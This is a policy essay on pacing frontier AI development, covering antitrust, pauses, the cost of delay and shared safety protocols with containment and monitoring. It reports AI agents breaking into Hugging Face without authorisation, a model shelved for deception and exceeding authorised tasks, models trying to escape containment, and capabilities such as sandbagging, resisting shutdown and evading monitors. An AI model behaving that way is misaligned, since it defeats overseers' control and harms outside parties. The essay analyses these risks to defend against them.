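The companies have found little support in Washington for an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators tried to add one to a defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, much more than Amodei's narrow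 waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts in November whether cooperation on safety needed special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

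Another expert said that under existing law, regulators and courts may not be allowed to excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because cheap work could be dangerous. An agreement to develop AI more slowly might face the same objection, even if everyone accepted that it reduced the risk.

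In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer who advises on competition, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. They can probably share test methods and incident reports at modest legal risk. Agreeing on how fast to train models or when to release them is much riskier, and a coordinated slowdown would depend on such agreements.

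### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has repeatedly paused or slowed its own work. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI described the September pause in "Managing frontier AI risk" and said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

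Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met its standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

The rest of the industry kept releasing new models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Five days later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's index, although only selected users could try it. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of Neon and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

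A company can slow down alone for a few weeks, or cancel a model, and still compete. OpenAI had selfish reasons to do so, because a company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own network. The simple game leaves out these risks, which make some restraint worthwhile whatever rivals do.

But the pauses were short and each followed a specific failure, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a company took the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. A company that fell a year behind might lose the customers, investors and staff it needed to catch up, and no frontier developer has tried a delay that long. OpenAI's restraint also did not visibly slow the rest of the industry.

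### Could a company simply stop?

Critics such as Steven Sinofsky say that executives who fear their own products should stop making them. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit similarly accuse the companies of replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. The critics are right that companies are able to stop. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to train a more capable model, and if executives believe a system is too dangerous to build, a rival's willingness to build it does not make it safer.

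According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic replies that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Whether a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier depends partly on who would replace it. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use it to justify continuing indefinitely.

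As a middle course between stopping permanently and waiting for everyone else to slow down, a company could slow down visibly for a fixed period, say what it wanted its rivals to do, and resume if they did not do it. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman has said that OpenAI will slow down without waiting for Congress. But OpenAI has so far paused to repair its own safeguards, not to make its rivals an offer. The fact that rivals kept releasing models during those pauses is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

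## Would a slowdown make the outcome safer?

Slowing down makes AI safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger faster than the delay adds to other dangers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the fullest sympathetic account of this trade-off. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who wrote the essay in a personal capacity, supports restraint but thinks many versions of it could do harm.

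His basic case is that people will fail if making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than they have. Automated safety research would help, but it also takes time. He argues that opponents who accept that time could realistically run out are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it does.

### What the extra time is for

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", has listed what he would do if development slowed. The list, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, includes much better interpretability, experienced outside auditors, stronger ways of controlling models, thorough investigations of individual incidents, and preparation for biological threats.

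Some of this mainly needs calendar time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. A smarter model would not have sped up the negotiations much. Auditors have to hire people, who then learn on the job. Altman seems to have had this kind of time in mind when he said, as Axios reported, that society might need a slower pace to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

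Better tests and stronger security need both time and capable models. The surest way to confirm that a task takes a person three months is to have someone do it, and evaluators also need a strong model to see whether the task is too easy. AI can quickly find flaws in old software, but the organisations that run it may take months to replace it.

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, argues that slow human work used to leave gaps between models, which gave researchers time to study the latest one and other people time to adapt. He wants developers to deliberately restore those gaps once AI automates the research. Otherwise, he expects a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. That would be 90 to 180 times faster. Chan and colleagues calculated a smaller speedup, tenfold within about 18 months, but even that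 would shorten the gaps to between nine and 18 days.

Alignment research depends most on having good models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to work on and mostly did theory and small experiments. In a pause today, they would still have current models, and Amodei argues that there is already plenty to learn from these. This weakens the comparison made by some critics, who expect a pause to bring back the conditions before GPT-3.

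Some failures may appear only in more capable models, however long researchers study today's models. This favours small increases in capability with long gaps between them over a single long pause. Carlsmith also wants restraint to apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. In 2025 Anthropic's alignment blog likewise said that solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years". These estimates are partly about different goals, since greatly reducing a risk is easier than being confident that it is small.

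Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the time gained from a slowdown to make people more intelligent, so that those people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects the biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade, and he doubts a slowdown would last that long.

### How long a delay is worth its cost

Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that weighs the deaths safe AI could have prevented during a delay against the risk of catastrophe. A simplified version works like this. Suppose that advanced AI built now would end in catastrophe with probability p, that waiting a year would lower this to q, and that a person has a probability m of dying of something else during that year. If safe AI would prevent such deaths, waiting improves the person's chances when:

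(1 − m)(1 − q) > 1 − p

If a person has a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, and waiting a year cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, their chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to about 84%. If the wait cuts the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, their chance falls slightly, from 95% to 94.8%. How fast the risk is falling matters most, and Bostrom finds that this holds even if the initial risk is 99%. He also finds that a delay of more than a few years is generally not worthwhile for people alive today.

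Carlsmith sets m, the annual death rate, at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, which assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Carlsmith also thinks future generations should count for a lot. For humanity as a whole, he replaces m with a rough 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

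The choice makes a large difference. For illustration, the table uses a risk from AI that starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year.

| Yearly risk from everything else | Longest delay that is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person, Bostrom's figure) | 3 years |
| 0.75% (a person, Carlsmith's figure) | 7 years |
| 0.1% (humanity, Carlsmith's figure) | 14 years |

If safety research cut the risk by only a twentieth each year, someone who accepted Bostrom's figure should not wait at all. But the calculation assumes that safe AI would prevent every ordinary death. If it prevented only half of them, each year of delay would lead to half as many avoidable deaths.

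Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years. He is less sure of this if other dangers grow during the delay, for example because existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He also criticises advocates who want something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because that standard could keep a pause going long after it had stopped helping.

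The slowdowns most executives have in mind would do less harm than this calculation implies, because AI would continue to improve. Altman says progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" but will still be rapid, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". This would sacrifice only some future acceleration, so new medicines could still arrive sooner than at the present pace.

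### Lead time and rivals who keep going

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can pause development for up to six months to work on safety before it loses first place. It could also continue at half speed for a year, since its rivals would gain half a month on it every month. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead".

The developer may have less time than it thinks. If it publishes a method that saves its rivals two months of work, a six-month lead falls to four. If somebody steals the model, the lead disappears immediately, apart from any advantage in chips and staff. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could also take a company's research ideas, even if the company never builds a dangerous model with them. Developers should therefore improve their security before they slow down.

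A slowdown that covers most developers could last longer, but somebody outside it could still catch up by finding better methods. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stop completely, the time it takes a rival to catch up is:

Months to catch up = 8 × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power)

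A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. Given the researchers' range of five to 14 months per halving, the first figure could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Progress might be slower during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to new methods, or faster if AI did the research.

Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could use limits on computing power to hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. Holding it back for decades would also mean restricting research into better methods, which is much easier to hide. He finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary" in itself.

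Lifland thinks the necessary work will take years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing to China. In *America First*, mtslive questions whether China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. The answer depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

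The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further than Lifland. He argues that the situation is dangerous enough that people at frontier companies should stop capabilities research even if nobody else does, partly because each person who stops makes it easier for others to do the same. In August, Mowshowitz wrote that he did not agree, but that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

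### A jump after the pause

During a limit on training, manufacturers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and companies could use both at once when the limit ended. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. If the largest training run would otherwise have grown fourfold each year, a two-year freeze would leave room for a 16-fold jump. A limit that doubled each year would leave room for only a fourfold jump after two years.

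AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump would happen only if the limit either ended suddenly or was evaded, and developers could then catch up with where they would have been without it. They probably would not catch up completely, because each training run teaches them how to do a larger one, and each better model brings in money and speeds up research. A jump would still be bad for safety, since it could rush developers through the period just before AI becomes very dangerous. Time is probably most valuable then, because researchers can study models close to the ones they are worried about.

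Critics cannot argue at full strength both that a leading developer would lose its lead by pausing alone and that the same pause would end in a sudden jump in capabilities. A large jump would let the developer catch up quickly, so it would lose little of its lead.

Gradual limits are the obvious way to avoid a jump. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI development and then resume in a worse position, and prefers adjusting its speed as conditions change. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof favors moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work does the most good.

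This could be an argument for waiting until that range is closer, but waiting is also risky. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, methods improve and developers release catastrophically dangerous models. Westover compares some current proposals to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. Carlsmith proposes building the means of slowing down now and using them as the evidence requires.

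### Stronger models for defence

Pachocki's strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure. He wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent new safeguards.

Much of this work can start with the models that developers already have. Pachocki says there is a "narrow window" to use the best available models to secure critical systems. That is a good reason to give defenders those models, but a weaker reason to train new ones. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is slowing development, but still thinks it is fine for the company to release the cybersecurity model it has already built. His condition is that OpenAI did not train the model while its agents were using their unauthorised message board.

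The objection that a slowdown would hurt defenders is stronger if only the most careful developers slow down. Suppose defenders normally get each new level of capability nine months before attackers can get it from a less careful developer. If only the careful developers pause for six months, the defenders' head start at the next level shrinks to three months. If everyone pauses, the head start stays at nine months, and defenders also get six extra months to prepare with the models they already have.

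More capable defensive systems would also have to be well aligned. An agent with access to a country's power grid could do great harm if it ignored the limits people set for it, so rushing its development could add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

### Who would control the pace

Carlsmith's main concern is that restraint could concentrate power. He thinks this is manageable within one country, because a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. AI companies could likewise remain separate and keep competing.

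Rival countries would find this harder. An international body might need to study secret American methods before it could approve an American model, and the US would worry that some of its staff were passing them to China. Countries could avoid this problem by merging their AI projects, or one powerful country could impose limits on the rest. In either case, a few people could end up controlling the most capable AI in the world. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting expiry dates on their powers, but he doesn't claim this would remove the danger.

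Power could also become concentrated without a slowdown. If one company automated AI research well before its rivals, its leaders might gain an advantage that no court or government could easily check. A regulator's power should therefore be compared with the power that unrestrained AI would create, which could be greater.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed an alternative in which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard says the frontier would then not advance "by definition", and the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for this research while obstructing others.

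Howard's rule would make it harder for one company to use its best model to build an even better one and pull further ahead, but it would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. If company A had the best model, company B could use it to build a better one. B would then have to stop using its own model for research, but A could use B's model to overtake B. A company could also avoid the restriction by keeping its best model secret, so that nobody could rank it. The rule would therefore do more to spread power than to slow AI. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it up to everyone, but he argues that a company with the best model should restrain itself first if it wants a slowdown.

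### Critics who reject the premise

Some opponents of a coordinated slowdown do not think AI is dangerous enough to justify one. Mark Zuckerberg thinks market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he said (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

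Zuckerberg is right that customers punish companies for failures they can see. But customers are much less likely to notice harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Liability covers some of that harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned. Markets also rely on customers learning from failures, and those lessons would come too late if people had lost control of AI.

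Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that current methods are leading to anything so dramatic. He told Scientific American that he expects progress to continue and perhaps speed up (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). He thinks Anthropic's figures on AI-written code show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap", and said, "I don’t really see the cause for concern."

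Writing more code is different from automating research, and the independent tests of whole research projects support his caution. But he spoke in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident showed that agents could take serious unauthorised actions without a major advance in automated research.

Giansiracusa also doubted that Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the ‘recursive self-improvement’ hype train". Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Warnings that its product is extraordinarily powerful might attract investors, and smaller competitors might find it harder to afford complying with strict rules.

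These are good reasons to distrust rules written by the companies, but they do not show that the warnings are false. Some people who worry about loss of control also fear regulatory capture. Westover, for example, expects that companies required to argue that their models are safe would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Opponents have financial interests too, since a slowdown could leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

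According to Mowshowitz, sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and how capable they expect it to become. The case for delay depends on such expectations. If the risk from AI were only 1% and fell by a quarter with each year of delay, the first year would reduce it by 0.25 percentage points. By either Bostrom's or Carlsmith's figure for ordinary deaths, that would not justify waiting even a year for the sake of people alive today. Ball, who takes a middle position, thinks things will probably go extremely well with "even moderate prudence", but that this would still take a large collective effort.

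### Which slowdowns hold up

The objections apply very differently depending on how long a slowdown lasts and who takes part.

| Slowdown | Objections it largely avoids | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer alone, for a few months | Long-delayed benefits; concentration of power; being overtaken, if the lead is secure | It may be too short for much alignment research |
| All developers in one country or alliance, for less than their lead over the rest | Being overtaken; some of the concern about concentrated power | Defenders lose part of their head start; theft could end the lead early |
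| All major developers worldwide, for a few years, with limits that rise in steps | Less careful rivals; a large jump; most of the defence argument | Secret research; concentration of power; some delayed benefits |
| Everyone, for decades | Less careful rivals, at first | Secret research; delayed benefits; concentration of power; a large jump if the agreement collapses |

A worldwide slowdown of a few years offers the best balance of benefits and drawbacks if the risk from AI is substantial and alignment research can reduce it quickly, but it is far harder to arrange than a pause by one company. It would do the most good as AI starts to take over AI research, because developers could then study models close to the dangerous ones while people were still involved in building their successors. Security must improve before then, and so must the tests and legal powers that a slowdown would rely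 on. People who think the risk is tiny could reasonably oppose a slowdown, but they have less reason to oppose these preparations, which have much smaller drawbacks and would be useful if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they expect.

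## What would shared safety protocols have to contain?

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" but did not describe the evidence that would show it. A shared safety protocol would have to specify that evidence, which systems it covers, what developers must do before they train or use one, and when they must stop. Several companies and the European Union have written parts of such a protocol. The weakest parts are the conditions for stopping and especially for starting again.

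### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs. Evaluators who test it 3,000 times would still see no misbehaviour about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). So if they run 3,000 tests and all are clean, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. For n clean tests, the rule is:

Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

Evaluators would need about three million tests without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million. If they see one failure in n tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they need some 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support a rate of 0.1%.

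"Reasonable doubt" is about how sure people must be that a system is safe, but they also have to decide how rare its failures must be. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in a million means one. A thousand clumsy emails a day might be tolerable, but one break-in a day would not be, so a protocol needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

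The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluators have learned about only 30 cases and the limit is about 10%. Tests are unrepresentative if the model can recognise them, or if people later give it tools and tasks that nobody tried.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing that in the air would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers test the parts instead and work out how likely several are to fail together. AI developers can do something similar:

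Chance of an undetected attempt = chance that the model attempts harm × chance that the monitor misses it

If 3,000 ordinary runs contain no attempts, the chance of an attempt in a given run is below 0.1%. If the monitor catches all of 300 staged attempts, the chance that it misses one is below 1%. Multiplying these limits puts the chance of a missed attempt below one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 tests to show directly. Confidence that both limits hold is lower than for either alone, but still at least 90%. This method fails if real attempts are harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely with a model that acts only when it expects to get away with it. For the worst harms, then, no practical number of tests alone could meet the letter's standard.

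### The rules that exist so far

Companies began publishing safety rules for their own frontier models in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised to publish such rules at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, four more joined later, and twelve had published a policy by 2025.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risk of loss of control, which the code defines as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett and colleagues).

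Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The code therefore mainly sets rules for models, unlike the other documents, which set rules for companies.

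| Document | What it governs | Threshold for automated AI research | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Models before release, and during development at the highest level | High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | At Critical, OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
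| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic's models, including internal use, through regular risk reports | AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers | Anthropic may pause or delay, but no threshold forces it to |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Release, and large-scale internal use at the research thresholds | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team working on AI at similar cost | No release until a safety case passes internal review; no automatic stop to training |
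| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The most capable general-purpose models, from development to use | None; each company defines its own levels of risk | A company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| Microsoft AI's draft code (September 2026) | The conduct of Microsoft's own models | Microsoft tracks dangerous capabilities in a separate framework | Models must not resist shutdown, which does not oblige Microsoft to order one |

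OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all look for a few capabilities that could cause enormous harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and add safeguards as models approach them. But the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. If AI made research three times as fast, that would probably meet Google DeepMind's threshold of substantially faster progress, but it could still fall short of OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup.

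The companies also define the harm differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian law, sets a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI has the clearest rule for stopping. The EU's rule also sets a real condition for going ahead, but each company defines acceptable risk for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Microsoft's plainest promise came in an interview, where Suleyman said the company would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

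All three frontier developers also let themselves adjust their safety commitments in response to what rivals do. OpenAI, for example, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the best argument for shared rules, since each company's commitments currently depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

### Which systems, and at what stage

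The research models that broke into Hugging Face were never meant for release. A protocol that applied only to models about to be released would have missed them, so a shared protocol also has to cover training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's rules for complying with European and Californian law cover its released models, but they cover internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight.

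A protocol also needs a way to decide which models count as frontier models. The simplest measure is the amount of computing power used in training, which companies know in advance. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But if better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, that threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its current level within two years to keep covering equally capable models. It would be safer to cover any model that either uses more than a set amount of computing power in training or performs about as well as models already covered.

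### Where to draw the thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which developers must add safeguards or stop. They must be able to measure that ability early enough to act.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows how hard it is to define a threshold that developers can promptly recognize they have crossed. OpenAI would cross it if AI produced a new generation of models in about four weeks, with an improvement comparable to that from o1 to o3, and sustained that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also counts a superhuman research agent as crossing it. Such an agent could appear sooner, but people could argue for months about whether it is superhuman.

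The solution is to set a warning level below the threshold. Suppose that the length of research task a model can complete doubles every four months, that developers test it every two months, and that they need six months to prepare the next safeguards. Task length could double twice in those eight months, so the warning level should be a quarter of the threshold. METR has long included this idea in its draft policies. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with cheap preliminary tests and adds more demanding measures only as a model gets closer to the frontier.

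Measurability can also distort the choice of thresholds. OpenAI gives its strictest treatment only to capabilities that meet five conditions, one of which is that it can measure them. It put three abilities in a weaker category for further research: deliberately underperforming on tests, replicating and resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. These abilities are closer to loss of control than most of the capabilities that trigger a halt. They can change what OpenAI requires for a model, but none of them triggers a halt by itself.

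On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* that all frontier developers agree on shared limits. These would restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They present the limits as compatible with continuing to build smarter AI.

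OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss:

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the right token a probability of 5% every time has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Developers already calculate perplexity and can predict it fairly well, so it would be a convenient trigger for fuller testing. But it would be a poor basis for the decision itself because, like loss, it gives little information about any particular dangerous ability.

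Altman and Brockman propose a better first threshold, which would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would tie the pace of development directly to oversight. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to "saying there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the current text, because companies cannot be held to a limit that has no number.

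### Keeping the rules up to date

Any number in a protocol will become outdated. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its original Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Even the 2025 version uses researchers' productivity in 2024 as its baseline, which will mean less and less to people who have never worked without AI.

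OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening them as capabilities grow. This seems right, because only some parts of a protocol become outdated quickly. A test can become useless within months, but a duty to report incidents or a rule about who may restart training does not depend on how capable the latest model is.

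Developers could give each test an expiry date. If nobody had renewed or replaced the test by then, they would have to assume that their model had crossed the threshold. An outdated protocol would then become stricter by default, which would give companies a reason to keep it current. Revisions could also weaken the protocol, because a company is most tempted to loosen a rule just as it is about to constrain the company. A shared protocol could let developers tighten rules at any time but forbid them from loosening one for a model already in training.

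### Making a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this model can work on our training code for three months without causing serious harm", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument in 2024. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. They also discussed relying on the judgement of AI advisers, which only helps if people know which advisers to trust.

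The easiest safety argument to test is that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and for years that argument was enough. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence in their safety. As models improve, this argument stops working, and developers need to rely on safeguards and alignment, for which the evidence is weaker.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new behaviour.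 The requirement would be an important change, since most earlier rules applied only before release.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. It had flown for decades, and AI companies may soon be able to cite a long record of use for their models too.

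A protocol can make it harder for a company to deceive itself by requiring each safety case to state what evidence would prove it wrong, and by paying a separate team to look for that evidence. The case should also list the warnings that staff raised and what was done about each one. These measures would not stop a company from deliberately writing a misleading case.

### Containment and monitoring

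Containment limits what a system can reach, so that misbehaviour does not cause damage outside the company. Monitoring alerts people when a system misbehaves or containment fails. A protocol should set the required results, such as no internet access during training, and how quickly people must be able to stop a run. It does not need to prescribe the technology, because such details would soon be outdated and could help attackers.

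OpenAI published its own safety rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the measures in detail.

During research, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished safety training and may work in much larger groups than a customer would use. OpenAI's example is 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Frontier training now runs without internet access behind several layers of isolation, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to get out. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models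 produce at this stage. If a model reaches the internet, an automatic system stops the job and alerts the security team.

OpenAI says the risk changes greatly when staff start using a model in their work, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before then, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying real programming sessions. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI continues to monitor everything it does. Outside organisations test the most capable models before public release, and OpenAI investigates misuse afterwards.

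OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order and is trying to reduce this delay to zero. The stop works even if an individual researcher's program has no off switch. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they don't include the time people take to decide. When a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A protocol should therefore limit the time between the first alert and the stop, and make the stop automatic if nobody has decided by then.

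These measures would address most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 and are more specific than anything in the company's earlier framework. But they are one company's description of its own practice, which it can change.

### Limits on AI's part in building its successors

Pachocki wants common requirements for when developers may keep scaling. He thinks the main challenge in automating AI research is keeping people involved in improving the systems, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. A rule that people must stay involved is too vague to check, since someone who approves changes too quickly to review them would still satisfy it.

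A protocol could instead reserve certain decisions for named people, including what a new model is trained to do, whether to start a large run, and any change to its monitors. It could forbid a model from grading its successor's safety tests. It could also require stronger checks once AI does a certain share of research with little supervision. By Anthropic's count, that share had reached 26% by August 2026. Such a limit is weak because companies decide how to count. A company could reduce its figure by having staff click "approve" more often.

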